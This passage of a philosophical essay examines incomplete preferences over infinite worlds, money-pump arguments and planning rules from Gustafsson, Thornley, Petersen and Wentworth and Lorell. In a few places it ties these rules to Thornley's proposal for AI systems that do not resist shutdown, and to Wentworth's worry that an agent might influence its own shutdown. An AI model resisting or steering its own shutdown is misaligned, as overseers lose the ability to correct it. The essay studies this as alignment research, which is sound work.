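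On this account, an agent can usually rank options for breakfast, because they have no predictable effect on the distant future. Decisions about humanity's survival or the values of later societies are harder to rank, because they affect how likely someone is to eventually create an infinite population, or how its members would be likely to live. Tarsney and Wilkinson think we should give such possibilities some probability, however small. They hope the correct theory will leave few real choices unranked, but concede that no one has found it yet.

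In *On infinite ethics*, Joe Carlsmith also thinks that current science points to finite causal influence, but he takes another route to infinite effects more seriously. In an infinite universe, infinitely many people very like the agent may face the same decision. Evidential decision theory judges an act partly by what it indicates about other people's acts. Suppose someone who accepts that theory can give $5,000 to save a life or spend it on a family holiday. Giving the money is strong evidence that infinitely many similar people give it too, so infinitely many lives are saved and infinitely many families miss a holiday. These gains and losses have no definite sum. An agent that reasoned this way could face choices that fall in a gap every day, even if its causal influence ended with heat death.

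### Letting the finite scenarios decide

In a 2018 blog post about Askell's thesis, the economist Tyler Cowen welcomes incomparability between infinite worlds. Our decisions have to allow for the universe being either finite or infinite. But if all our options are incomparable in the infinite scenarios, Cowen argues, those scenarios give us no reason to prefer any option, so we can choose based on the finite ones. The agent can then cure the fifty people for the usual reasons.

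But some options are comparable in infinite scenarios, as with the change from 50% to 51%. Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that anyone who weighs total welfare by its probability should prefer such an infinite gain to any finite one. In those cases, the finite scenarios would not affect the choice.

Ignoring the infinite scenarios only when the agent cannot compare them leads to a different problem, which Cowen does not discuss. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the universe is infinite. It has three acts, which lead to E, O and E− if the universe is infinite and to total welfare of 0, 1 and 2 if it is finite. The agent cannot compare O with E or E−, so it ranks the O act against the other two by their welfare in the finite scenario. It therefore prefers the O act to the E act, and the E− act to the O act. But it can compare E with E−. The E act has a 90% chance of being better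 by 1 and a 10% chance of being worse by 2, an expected advantage of 0.7. The agent therefore prefers the E act to the E− act, and its preferences form a circle like those of Omohundro's driver.

### Letting duties decide

An agent could cure the fifty because it has a duty to help people, whatever happens in the rest of the universe. Askell notes that Kant recognised a duty of beneficence and that Aristotle thought virtuous people use their property to help others. An agent that acts on such a duty does not need to rank the two worlds.

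Askell tries to show that this only moves the difficulty. The argument uses Infinite Act Pareto, the principle that it is wrong to choose an act that leaves infinitely many people worse off than an alternative would, and nobody better off. Askell also assumes that exact duplicates of acts are equally right or wrong, that other people could fill the same roles, and that adding options never makes a wrong act right.

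An agent might have to choose among six acts that lead to the worlds C1, S1, C2, S2, C3 and S3. The duty to help makes it wrong to bring about S1 when C1 is available. The same is true of S2 when C2 is available and S3 when C3 is available, because those pairs are duplicates of the first. Infinite Act Pareto makes it wrong to bring about C2 instead of S1, C3 instead of S2, or C1 instead of S3. All six acts are therefore wrong. No agent is likely to face such a choice, so Askell gives another version that uses transitivity and considers the acts two at a time.

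A strict Kantian could reject Infinite Act Pareto. Kant held that we must tell the truth even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is, and someone that strict might keep a duty even if doing so made the world infinitely worse. Askell expects most people to find this unacceptable. A defender of duties might do better to follow Justin Snedegar, who argues that our reasons depend on the alternatives. Saving one child can be right when the alternative is saving none, but wrong when the alternative is saving three. This blocks the version of the argument that uses transitivity, but it leaves open what an agent should do when all six acts are available.

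Since an agent will probably never meet that choice, a duty to help may be good enough to settle what it should do about the fifty people. But it won't settle every gap, because nobody has an obvious duty to bring about a future in which people alternately have 3 and 4 instead of one in which they have 2 and 6.

### Picking without preferring

An agent can also simply pick. The woman choosing between the two flats can toss a coin and sign a lease without deciding that the flat she gets is at least as good as the other. Unlike preferring that flat, picking it doesn't commit her to paying even a little to keep it, choosing it again in the same circumstances, or preferring it to anything worse than the flat she turned down.

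An agent that follows the permissive rule can likewise act promptly on the cure without changing its ranking, so the need to act gives it no reason to complete the ranking. Only the strict rule would leave it unable to choose, and having gaps does not oblige it to adopt that rule. It could even routinely choose the cure, which would avoid Askell's puzzle about duties, provided the agent did not regard leaving people sick as wrong.

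Given that proviso, picking does little for the fifty. If the agent tosses a coin and it lands the wrong way, they stay sick, and the agent has done nothing wrong by its own standards. The same is true if the alternative to curing them is torture.

Picking also settles only one choice at a time. Suppose the agent has chosen the ordinary cure and then gets a chance to change its mind. It may switch to leaving the fifty sick, because the two outcomes are incomparable, and later switch again, for the same reason, to curing them at their descendants' expense. Through two permitted switches, it has reached the one act that the permissive rule excluded when all three were available.

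## A chain of trades that leaves an agent worse off

The two permitted switches that led from the ordinary cure to the harmful one form a money pump, and the worlds E, O and E− give a simpler one. Suppose E will come about unless an agent accepts a swap. Someone offers O in exchange for E. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. The same person then offers E− in exchange for O, and again the agent may accept. E− will now come about, although the agent could have kept E by refusing the first offer. Compared with E, Person 0 has lost all their welfare and nobody has gained any.

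Ruth Chang suggested the general form of this pump in 1997, and Gustafsson (2022) examines it in detail in *Money-Pump Arguments*. It needs three options: the one the agent starts with, a slightly worse version of it, and another that the agent cannot compare with either. For everyday options such as an apple and an orange, Gustafsson stipulates that the two can remain incomparable after one is made slightly worse. No such stipulation is needed for infinite worlds, because the impossibility proof already relied on E− to show that O is not tied with E. *Why Not Subagents?*, a post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, calls this pattern strong incompleteness and notes that no utility function can represent it.

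The loss can also grow with further swaps. From E−, the agent may move to O−, then to a version of E in which persons 0 and 2 both have welfare 0, and so on. After 2,000 permitted swaps, a thousand people have lost their welfare.

A sceptic might reply that nobody can reach E− by trading, because a world with two swaps in its history is a different world from one with none. Gustafsson's general answer to such replies is that we should treat two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. An agent that cares only about people's welfare has no reason to distinguish E− with the swaps from E− without them.

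### From a permitted loss to a forced one

The agent can lose in this pump but doesn't have to, because it can refuse either swap without acting against any preference. Omohundro's driver can't, because she always strictly prefers the next city to the one she is in. Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step, and he considers pumps that aren't forcing poor schemes for exploitation. Here, the exploiter might trade O for E, only for the agent to refuse the next trade.

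An agent that knows both offers in advance can protect itself by refusing the first. Gustafsson argues that it must:

1. Accepting both swaps is irrational, because the agent knowingly ends up with something worse than it could have kept.
2. If the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order, at least one of the two choices must be irrational.
3. The second choice is not, because E is no longer available by then and the agent does not prefer O to E−.
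4. So the first choice is irrational. What the agent in fact does later cannot change this, so accepting O is irrational even if the agent would have gone on to keep it.

The general lesson is a rule of precaution: avoid an option that might turn out worse than its alternative and cannot turn out better. This rule stops the simple pump, but Gustafsson uses it to build a forcing one. Let E−− be E with persons 0 and 2 both lowered to 0. The agent holds E and knows that it will receive the following offers in order, and that the series ends as soon as it accepts one:

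1. E− in exchange for E
2. E−− in exchange for E
3. O in exchange for E
4. O− in exchange for E

The agent reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where it might keep E or take O−, since it cannot compare them. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with O−, which is worse than O, or with E, which is no better than O. As a precaution, it would accept O. The second offer is then in effect a choice between E−− and O, and the agent might take either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with E−−, which is worse than E−, or with O, which is no better than E−. As a precaution, the agent accepts E− immediately, although it would have kept E by refusing all four offers.

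Gustafsson does not discuss infinite worlds, but the argument fits them well. In its general form, it assumes that if a gap between two options remains after one is made worse, it also remains after the other is made worse in some way. That assumption holds here because the sum preorder does not rank any version of E in the list against any version of O.

Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires complete preferences. An agent can meet this requirement without having considered every pair of options, as long as it has a procedure for ranking any pair, just as a calculator can find any sum without storing every answer. The gap between E and O still counts as incompleteness, because it remains after the agent has compared them.

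### Remembering what it turned down

Elliott Thornley proposes a policy that blocks these pumps without filling any gaps. Under this policy, an agent never chooses an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has swapped E for O will refuse E−, because E− is worse than E. It can pick O over E− without preferring O.

Thornley also argues that the policy never requires the agent to act against a preference. The argument assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and that it can predict its later choices. Suppose the agent turns down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. The policy then rules out Y because Y is worse than X, so the agent must choose Z. This would go against a preference only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and an agent with foresight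 would not have given up X to choose between two worse options. The same reasoning applies to longer series of trades.

The policy also blocks the forcing pump. An agent that has refused E− will not accept E−− at the second offer, and one that has refused O will not accept O− at the fourth. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to E or O. Neither is worse than E−, and E is better, so precaution now requires the agent to refuse E−.

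The proof does not apply if the agent lacks foresight. Suppose the agent swaps E for O, and O is then unexpectedly withdrawn, leaving only E− and E−−. Both are worse than E, so the agent must break its policy whichever it picks. Thornley would blame such a loss on the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences. That seems right, because an agent with complete preferences that ranked O above E would have made the same swap and suffered the same loss.

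### Whether past options should matter

Gustafsson discusses a close relative of Thornley's policy, the Conservative Approach, on which an agent follows the plan it has adopted unless it prefers to depart from it. Gustafsson grants that requiring agents to follow this approach would block the money pump for completeness, but sees no basis for the requirement. In the forcing pump, the agent had a reason not to plan on O−, because it could have O instead. By the fourth offer it has turned down O, so that reason is gone, and it prefers none of its remaining options to O−. The lost chance of O is a sunk cost, like the price of a concert ticket that a sick person can no longer use.

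The comparison with the ticket is imperfect, because people who let sunk costs guide them often act against their preferences, as when someone with a fever goes to the concert only because she has paid. Under Thornley's policy, past choices affect what the agent does only when its preferences don't settle the matter. Gustafsson recognises that the Conservative Approach shares this feature and asks only why it would be irrational to deviate from that approach.

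Thornley doesn't need an answer to Gustafsson if the question is what an AI system will do. Gustafsson agrees that once E is gone, the agent may rationally choose O or E−. An agent that always keeps O therefore chooses rationally at that point and loses nothing. Gustafsson must say that it went wrong earlier by accepting O, even if it was certain it would keep O, and this is hard to believe. Developers who tested such an agent for losses would find none, so avoiding losses would give them no reason to train away the gaps in its preferences.

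Gustafsson's objection still identifies a weakness. At the second swap, an agent with no preference between O and E− has no welfare-based reason to keep O. The policy must come from somewhere else, such as training or a habit of following plans. The agent also needs a record of the worlds it has turned down, because if it forgot that it ever held E, it could accept E− without noticing the loss.

Gustafsson's conclusion also implies that no rational agent could satisfy both Strong Pareto and Permutation Invariance, which is a serious drawback in infinite ethics. Some readers will see this as a reason to doubt the premise that past options never matter. Alternatively, the argument might work for apples and oranges but fail for E and O, because it requires the series of trades to be possible, and perhaps nobody could ever offer a choice between infinite worlds. It would not be enough for the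 trades to be unlikely, because Gustafsson holds that an agent's rationality should not depend on which situations it happens to meet.

### A general rule for planning with gaps

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops the idea of remembering earlier options into a general rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The paper supports Thornley's proposal for building AI systems that do not resist shutdown, which relies on gaps in the systems' preferences.

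The rule extends strong maximality, a simpler rule from the philosopher Richard Bradley. Under strong maximality, an agent rules out every option that is worse than another, then any option tied with one already ruled out, and repeats until there are no more to remove. Petersen applies this to whole plans and adds a condition about the past. A plan is permissible if it survives among the plans still available and no acceptable plan at an earlier stage was better than it.

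At the start of the simple pump, the agent has three plans: keep E, swap once and keep O, or swap twice and get E−. The rule excludes the third plan because E is better than E−. If the agent swaps once, the rule still excludes the plan that ends in E−, even though E is no longer available.

The rule requires preferences to meet a condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. If each option in a cycle is at least as good as the next, none may be strictly better than the next. The sum preorder meets this condition because it is transitive. An agent that treated options it could not compare as tied would fail it, and strong maximality would then leave that agent with nothing to choose. It would rule out E− because E is better, O because it is tied with E−, and E because it is tied with O.

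Petersen proves results for agents that plan in different ways. The decision problems are finite, and the agent's preferences stay the same throughout.

A naive agent picks its favourite plan at each stage without asking whether it will later abandon it. If the agent knows everything that will happen, a plan that Dynamic Strong Maximality permits at the start remains permissible as the agent carries it out, and any plan permissible later was permissible at the start. The agent can end up with exactly the outcomes that strong maximality allows at the outset. Earlier and later choices also agree when the agent faces chance events, provided that the probabilities of those events do not depend on what it plans to do afterwards.

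A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and works backwards from them. If it might later choose any of several options, it considers each possibility separately and compares the resulting plans. Petersen shows that strong maximality alone does not always protect this agent from a loss, but Dynamic Strong Maximality does. For sophisticated agents, the result also holds when the probabilities of chance events depend on the agent's plans.

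A resolute agent chooses a plan at the start and carries it out even if it would otherwise prefer something else later. Petersen gives no separate proof for this case, because such an agent never follows a plan that looked worse than another at the start.

These results set a stricter standard than avoiding forcing pumps. Petersen wants agents that never accept a sure loss, even when their preferences permit it, and never pass up a sure gain. Suppose an agent holds E− and can swap it for O, and then O for E. If it swaps only when it prefers the next item to the one it holds, it refuses O and keeps E−. Petersen thinks Wentworth and Lorell assumed a short-sighted rule like this when they argued that agents with gaps follow dominated plans. Dynamic Strong Maximality rules out keeping E−, so the agent must swap it for O, and may then keep O or swap it for E.

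### Behaviour that drifts towards a completion

An agent that remembers what it has turned down may start to act as if its preferences were complete. After giving up E, it refuses to trade O for E−, much as it would if it preferred O. More offers could similarly settle its choices between other options it doesn't rank. Petersen calls this trammelling and asks how far it can go.

Petersen and Eric Chen argue that nothing troubling happens when the agent knows its whole decision problem. They imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it still does not prefer hay to water. It picked one of two permissible plans and is now following it. Similarly, the agent that keeps O is completing a plan that was permissible from the start, and E− was never among the outcomes it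 might have chosen.

The argument doesn't cover an agent that is unaware of what lies ahead. Suppose it chooses between E and O, believing the choice to be final, and picks O. Someone then makes an unexpected offer of E−. The agent never had to choose between O and E− when it made its first decision, but if it wants to avoid loss, it must now keep O. Petersen accepts that this is drift, and proves limits on it for decision problems without chance events:

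- If the new offers bring no new outcomes, the agent's choice among the outcomes it could originally have chosen stays as free as before.
- If new outcomes appear and preferences are transitive, the choice stays free whenever no two available outcomes are comparable and no outcome anywhere in the agent's ranking is better than any of them.
- If comparability is transitive as well, the outcomes divide into classes, with every pair inside a class comparable and no pair across classes comparable. There are then at least as many outcomes among which choice is guaranteed to stay free as there are classes. Whenever the best outcomes of some number of classes are available, choice stays free among at least that many outcomes.

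The theorem about classes sets a minimum for the choices that remain free, although Petersen describes these limits as a permanent upper bound on completion. The theorem doesn't count the gaps that may close. For an agent that ranks only E, O, E− and O−, the classes are {E, E−} and {O, O−}. The theorem guarantees that the choice between E and O stays free. It doesn't guarantee that the gap between O and E− stays open, and the unexpected offer closed that gap in practice.

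### The limits among infinitely many worlds

A theorem that counts classes seems most reassuring when there are many of them, and with infinite worlds there can be an enormous number. Suppose every person has a different finite string of digits as a name. For each infinite string, there is a possible world in which a person has 1 if their name is the beginning of that string, and 0 otherwise. In the world for 3333…, the fortunate people are 3, 33, 333 and so on. In the world for 3344…, they are 3, 33, 334, 3344 and so on. Only persons 3 and 33 are fortunate in both worlds, so infinitely many people do better in each world than in the other. The same is true of any two infinite strings, because they differ from some digit onwards. There are as many infinite strings of digits as real numbers, so there are equally many of these worlds, and no two of them are comparable.

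Suppose an agent ranks only these worlds and, for each, a slightly worse version in which one fortunate person has 0. Each world then forms a class with its worse version, and Petersen's theorem about classes guarantees free choice among all the better versions. But the agent may also face infinitely many pairs made up of the worse version of one world and the better version of another, and all of those gaps remain exposed to drift. The agent could therefore lose infinitely many gaps even though infinitely many others are guaranteed to survive.

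A bigger difficulty arises if the agent ranks every world in which people have 0 or 1. The world in which everyone has 1, the uniform world, is better than both E and O and so comparable with each, but E and O are still not comparable with each other. Comparability is therefore not transitive, so the worlds do not divide into classes and the theorem about classes does not apply. Petersen's other limit for new outcomes requires that nothing in the ranking is better than the available worlds. No pair of incomparable worlds meets this requirement, because the uniform world is better than all the others. These two limits therefore guarantee nothing to an agent that ranks the full range of infinite worlds, although they still apply if it ranks only a suitable smaller set.

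This doesn't prove that drift will be severe, but one choice can settle many later ones. In world D, the even-numbered people have 2 and the rest have 0, so D and the uniform world are incomparable under the sum preorder. Suppose an agent believes that it faces a final choice between these two, and picks D. It then gets an unexpected offer of O in exchange for D. It cannot compare O with D either, but it refuses because O is worse than the uniform world, which it has turned down. For the same reason, it will refuse any other world in which everyone has 0 or 1 and infinitely many odd-numbered people have 1. There are as many such worlds as real numbers, so one arbitrary pick has settled that many choices that the preorder leaves open.

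Drift of this kind still differs from a completion, because the agent's policy remains impartial between people. An agent that has turned down E keeps O over E−. The rearrangement from the impossibility proof swaps O and E−, and turns E into a version of O in which person 0 also has 1. An agent that had turned down that version would take E− over O, because O is worse than the world it gave up. The policy therefore treats the two cases alike. A completion that ranks O above E− does so regardless of what the agent has turned down, so it is partial.

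### Moving the completion to the start

In the comments on the post, Wentworth objects that Petersen avoids drift only by defining it too narrowly. As Wentworth understands the rule, the agent somehow picks one of its permissible plans at the start, then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit that plan. Its preferences are then completed all at once instead of gradually. Someone who wants a machine that never tries to influence its own shutdown would get little reassurance from knowing that it could permissibly have chosen a different plan.

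Petersen replies that choosing a plan does not show a preference for it. An agent that picks O from E, E− and O may pick E when it faces the same options again. We also cannot describe the agent as ranking two options equally when it cannot compare them. Suppose it sometimes chooses E and sometimes O− from E, E− and O−, and we infer that it ranks E and O− equally. We would then predict that it always chooses O from E, O− and O, because O is better than O− and so would also be better than E. But it may still choose E.

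Petersen and Wentworth are both right, but about different things. Petersen has shown that the ranking the agent uses to select its plan still has gaps. Wentworth asks how the agent behaves after it selects a plan, which depends on how much the plan covers. A plan that ends with O settles very little, since any complete ranking with O at the top would explain it. A plan for every offer that might arrive settles far more, and a system that searches for its weaknesses in advance, as Omohundro expects, would have reason to make one. Even that plan need not follow a single complete ranking, because Dynamic Strong Maximality allows the agent to keep E if an offer of O arrives on Monday and to accept the same offer on Tuesday. The agent's choices would fit one strict order only if it also committed to such an order, perhaps by drawing one at random.

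### Trades without end

All of Petersen's results concern finite decision problems. In an unending series of trades, even agents with complete preferences can lose money. Gustafsson describes an exploiter who offers a little more money at each step. The agent can stop at any point and keep its winnings, but if it accepts every offer, it must return all the money and pay an extra sum.

The same can happen with infinite worlds. Suppose an agent holds E, and each offer raises one more odd-numbered person from 0 to 1. If the agent ever refuses, it keeps the world it has reached, but if it accepts every offer, it gets E−. Each swap is an improvement by Strong Pareto, yet taking them all leaves the agent with a world worse than E. This loss doesn't depend on gaps in the agent's ranking, so filling them would not prevent it.

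Gustafsson argues that complete preferences do not require the agent to accept every offer. If they did, an agent with foresight would see at the first offer that accepting leads to E−, and would refuse, which contradicts the supposition. A similar argument shows that the agent is not permitted to accept every offer, given a rule against options that could end worse than anything the alternative could lead to.

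It is less clear where the agent should stop. However many offers it has accepted, it could help one more person by accepting the next and then stopping. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that the agent keep what it started with, because any reason for stopping at a particular later number would be arbitrary. In this case, that would leave every odd-numbered person at 0, although the agent could safely have helped as many of them as it liked. Gustafsson accepts that even a rational agent must pass up a sure gain in such a series, and therefore counts only exploitation as a sign of irrationality.

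No agent meets Petersen's stricter standard here. Every plan to stop is worse than the plan to stop one offer later, and never stopping is worse than stopping at any point, so strong maximality rules out every plan. Thornley's policy does not help if the agent applies it one swap at a time, because each new world is better than all those it has given up. The agent would have to apply the policy to the whole series.

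By contrast, the policy works as well as a complete ranking in an unending series of trades between worlds the agent cannot compare. Suppose the offers are O, E−, O−, E−− and so on, with one more person losing their welfare at each step after the first. An agent with a complete and transitive ranking might accept O, but it would then refuse E−. An agent with gaps in its ranking that follows Thornley's policy also refuses E−, because it has already turned down E.

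## Committing to a complete ranking before the offers arrive

An agent that remembers what it has turned down can avoid trading its way to something worse, but it may still pass up improvements. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that an agent with gaps in its ranking should expect this and fill them in advance, because a more complete ranking would serve even its original preferences better. The argument applies even if nobody is trying to exploit the agent, as long as the agent expects ordinary offers, some of which it would refuse because of a gap.

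The question first came up about financial markets, when Wentworth argued in an earlier post that a market of traders might be impossible to exploit even though no utility function describes it. Nate Soares objected that the traders would sign contracts with one another until a utility function did describe the market. Wentworth and Lorell extend this objection to any agent with gaps in its preferences by treating the agent as a committee in which every member can veto a trade.

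### A contract about pizza

John and David have to choose a pizza together. Both like sausage best and cheese least. In between, John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They will get three offers to exchange their current pizza for one with a random topping, and they accept only if both prefer the new one.

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but cannot compare anchovy with either. John blocks any exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and David blocks any exchange of anchovy for pepperoni. Yet the two exchanges together would replace mushroom with pepperoni, which both of them want. So before the offers arrive, they sign a contract in which John agrees to stop blocking the first exchange and David the second. Their joint ranking is now complete, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy,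 mushroom and cheese.

The contract may be unfair to David if chances to exchange anchovy for pepperoni are too common. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to let chance decide who gives up a veto. Suppose the pair start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. Their chances of ending up with each topping are then:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
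|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 0.8% | 10.4% | 16.8% | 23.2% | 48.8% |
| Both give them up | 0.8% | 5.6% | 15.2% | 29.6% | 48.8% |
| John gives his up, David does so with probability 7/9 | 0.8% | 5.6% | 16.8% | 28.0% | 48.8% |

If both give up their vetoes, anchovy becomes slightly rarer, which David may mind. The randomised contract keeps anchovy exactly as common as before and only moves 4.8 percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni.

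Suitable probabilities exist for other patterns of offers too. John's concession makes anchovy more common and David's makes it rarer. If the two concessions together leave anchovy rarer than at the start, John and David can reduce the probability of David's concession until anchovy is back at its original level. If anchovy has become more common, they can reduce the probability of John's instead.

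The same method works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and cannot compare a third with either. According to Wentworth and Lorell, such an agent can always improve its prospects by adding preferences, so its ranking is stable only when no such trio remains. Having no preference then works like a tie. If the agent has no preference between X and Y and none between Y and Z, it can have none between X and Z, since the three would otherwise form another such trio. The options therefore fall into groups that the agent can number from worst to best, and those numbers are a utility function.

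### Infinite worlds instead of toppings

E−, O and E have the same pattern as mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni, though Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss infinite worlds. Suppose an agent will start with either E− or O, each with probability 1/2. It will then get a single offer, equally likely to be E or O, and it accepts only a world it strictly prefers to the one it has.

If the agent starts with E−, it accepts E but refuses O. If it starts with O, it keeps O whatever it is offered. It therefore has a 1/4 chance of ending with E, a 1/4 chance of ending with E− and a 1/2 chance of ending with O.

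Now suppose the agent first adopts the order E, O, E−, from best to worst. It will then also exchange E− for O, and O for E, so it ends with E or O, each with probability 1/2. With these numbers, adopting the order moves a probability of 1/4 from E− to E and leaves O as likely as before, without any randomising.

The commitment looks attractive even to an agent that cares only about welfare and cares about everyone equally, because it raises person 0's chance of having welfare 1 from 1/4 to 1/2 and leaves everyone else's chances the same. But the new ranking puts E above O and O above E−, and no impartial ranking can do either. So the agent seems to have an impartial reason to adopt a ranking that isn't impartial.

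We can explain this by thinking of the agent as a committee of two. One member might rank the four worlds, from best to worst, as E, E−, O, O−, and the other as O, O−, E, E−. They agree only that E is better than E− and that O is better than O−, and these are the only comparisons in the impartial ranking. But each member favours some people over others, as every completion of that ranking must. The committee chooses impartially only because its members can veto each other, and under the contract they lose some of those vetoes.

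### The mirror case

Suppose instead that the agent will start with O− or E, each with probability 1/2, and that the offer is again equally likely to be O or E. If the agent keeps its gaps, it ends with O with probability 1/4, O− with probability 1/4 and E with probability 1/2. If it first adopts the order O, E, O−, it ends with O or E, each with probability 1/2, so this time the commitment benefits person 1.

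The two cases differ only in which person has which welfare level. If person 0 exchanges welfare with person 1, person 2 with person 3 and so on, every world in the first case turns into its counterpart in the second. An impartial agent therefore has exactly the same reason to commit in both, but it ends up ranking E above O in one and O above E in the other. The ranking depends on the agent's forecast of which worlds it will start with and which it will be offered, not on any judgement that one population is better.

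An agent that is unsure which case it will face can combine the two orders. Suppose it gives the first case a probability of 80% and the mirror case 20%. If it keeps its gaps, it ends with E 30% of the time, O 45%, E− 20% and O− 5%. It can do better by ranking both E and O above E− and O−, then ranking E above O with probability 80% and O above E otherwise. It then ends with E and O half the time each, because the 20% chance of E− has moved to E and the 5% chance of O− has moved to O.

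If the two cases are equally likely, the agent can treat E and O as tied. This ranking seems fairer, but it is still not impartial because it has to put O above E−.

### Better chances without a better outcome

In the first case, the commitment improves the agent's overall chances but never gives it a world that it prefers to the one it would otherwise have had. If it starts with E− and is offered O, it ends with O instead of E−. If it starts with O and is offered E, it ends with E instead of O. The agent cannot compare the worlds in either pair, and the commitment changes nothing for the other combinations of start and offer.

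Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend the principle that an agent must prefer one gamble to another if it offers the same chances of outcomes that the agent likes better. The rival principle, Statewise Maximality, allows an agent not to prefer a gamble if the agent is certain not to prefer its outcome to the other gamble's. An agent that accepted Statewise Maximality could know exactly how the commitment would change its chances and still have no reason to make it. Wentworth and Lorell's argument therefore works only for agents that judge gambles by their overall chances.

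### What the agent has to know in advance

Adopting the order E, O, E− is an improvement only for an agent that does not yet know where it will start. If the agent already knows that it has E−, adopting the order replaces a half chance of E− with a half chance of O, and the agent cannot compare the two. If it knows that it has O, adopting the order replaces the certainty of O with an even chance of E or O, and again it has no preference.

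But knowing the starting point does not always remove the reason to commit. John and David knew they would start with cheese, but not what their first offer would be. Similarly, an agent might start with a world in which everyone has 0, and expect an offer of either E− or O, followed by an offer of either E or O. It will accept either first offer, because both worlds are better than the one it has. It is then in the same position as in the earlier case, so it gains by committing before the first offer arrives.

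The agent also needs an accurate forecast of the offers. Suppose it adopts the order E, O, E−, expecting to end with E and O equally often, but three out of four offers turn out to be E. It then ends with E with probability 3/4 and O with probability 1/4. If it had kept its gaps, the probabilities would have been 3/8 for E, 1/8 for E− and 1/2 for O. The commitment rules out E− but also makes O less likely, and the agent cannot say whether that is an improvement overall. With the right forecast, it would always have ranked O above E−, but it would have ranked E above O with a probability of only 1/3 and otherwise treated the two as tied.

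An accurate forecast seems hard to obtain. Nobody trades infinite worlds, so the forecast would have to cover decisions that change the chances of different infinite futures, such as decisions about the values of an infinite society. The agent would have little evidence about which of these decisions it will face, and a different guess could reverse its ranking of E and O.

Wentworth and Lorell accept that forecasts change, and suggest that the agent may need to commit to a policy that allows for new information rather than to fixed preferences. The difference matters for infinite worlds because an agent with such a policy can stop favouring E once it no longer expects the offers that made this useful, while an agent that has rewritten its values would go on favouring E as long as it kept the new values.

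Some swaps may also be impossible. A comment on the post points out that the argument works only if the agent can reverse its trades and has several opportunities to trade. Suppose that O, once chosen, can never be exchanged for E. An agent that has agreed to exchange E− for O then ends with E with probability 1/4 and O with probability 3/4. Nothing offsets the increase in O, so the result is incomparable with keeping the gaps. This seriously limits how far the argument applies to choices about who will ever live, because many of those choices are final.

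Finally, Wentworth and Lorell assume a finite number of options. With infinitely many, there might always be a better commitment, as in the unending series of trades where the agent could always help one more person. They mention that this would not happen if the space of possibilities were compact, which roughly means that any sequence of commitments has some limit that the agent could also choose. They do not ask whether this condition holds for infinite worlds.

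Even if it is, the agent has no individual reason to fill most gaps. In the comments, Wentworth grants that when a swap has zero probability, the agent is indifferent between filling the gap and leaving it. An agent can give a positive probability to at most as many separate offers as there are whole numbers, but there are far more infinite worlds than that, no two of which are comparable. Still, one commitment can fill many gaps at once, because an agent that ranks E above O must, by transitivity, also rank E above the infinitely many worlds that are worse than O.

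### Planning without a ranking

John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, since they refuse anchovy without considering whether it might lead to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell call this inconsistent myopia. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that an agent that also looked ahead while trading would not need the contract.

Thornley proposes the Caprice rule, which adapts a rule that Brian Weatherson devised for agents with several probability functions. Caprice applies to an agent that scores its options on several utility functions and has a gap between two options when the functions rank them differently. The agent must not make a series of trades if another available series would score at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the remaining series. The rule includes Thornley's policy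 of never settling for something worse than an option already turned down, and it also prevents the agent from settling for something worse than an option it could still reach.

Like Petersen's planning rule, the Caprice rule requires an agent to make at least the first exchange if it knows it can exchange E− for O and then O for E. The agent never ends with E− even without a contract, so a contract could not move any probability away from E−.

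If the agent cannot see the later offer, it will sometimes keep E− when it could have had E. Thornley argues that this puts no pressure on the agent to change. It doesn't know what it has missed, like someone who fails to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

Wentworth replies that Thornley has left out the usual case, in which agents think about the future without knowing which offers they will get. When someone offers John and David anchovy for mushroom, they cannot tell whether they will later get a chance to exchange anchovy for pepperoni. Wentworth also suspects that Thornley's examples work only because they are so small, which in effect gives most trades zero probability. No agent in these examples prefers keeping the gaps in its preferences to filling them.

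Thornley answers by treating the first exchange as a gamble. Suppose the agent has E− and can swap it for O, after which it has an even chance of being offered E. If it would accept that offer, swapping now gives it an even chance of ending up with E or O. The agent compares this gamble with E− and chooses whichever it prefers. If it has no preference, neither choice is a mistake. The impartial ranking gives no preference here, because infinitely many odd-numbered people have better chances under the gamble and infinitely many even-numbered people have worse ones.

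Thornley is right that the agent may keep E−. Someone might object that the agent should take O because doing so cannot turn out worse than keeping E− and may turn out better, since the agent gets E if the offer comes. But preferring gambles on this basis can produce circular preferences, as Francis and Gustafsson show with three gambles over outcomes related in the same way as E, O and E−.

Thornley's answer must also cover an agent that doesn't yet know whether it will start with E− or O. Such an agent has to plan whether to exchange E− for O and whether to exchange O for E, which gives it four plans.

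| If it has E− and the offer is O | If it has O and the offer is E | Chances of E, O and E− | Order of worlds that fits the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | None |
| Accept | Accept | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | E, O, E− |
| Accept | Refuse | 1/4, 3/4, 0 | O, E, E− |
| Refuse | Accept | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | E, E−, O |

Of the four plans, only refusing both exchanges is worse than another, because it gives worse chances than accepting both. An agent that judges gambles by their chances and applies the Caprice rule to whole plans will therefore pick any of the other three. It then has to keep to its plan after learning where it starts, but this never requires it to act against a preference, because the plan only covers choices where it has none.

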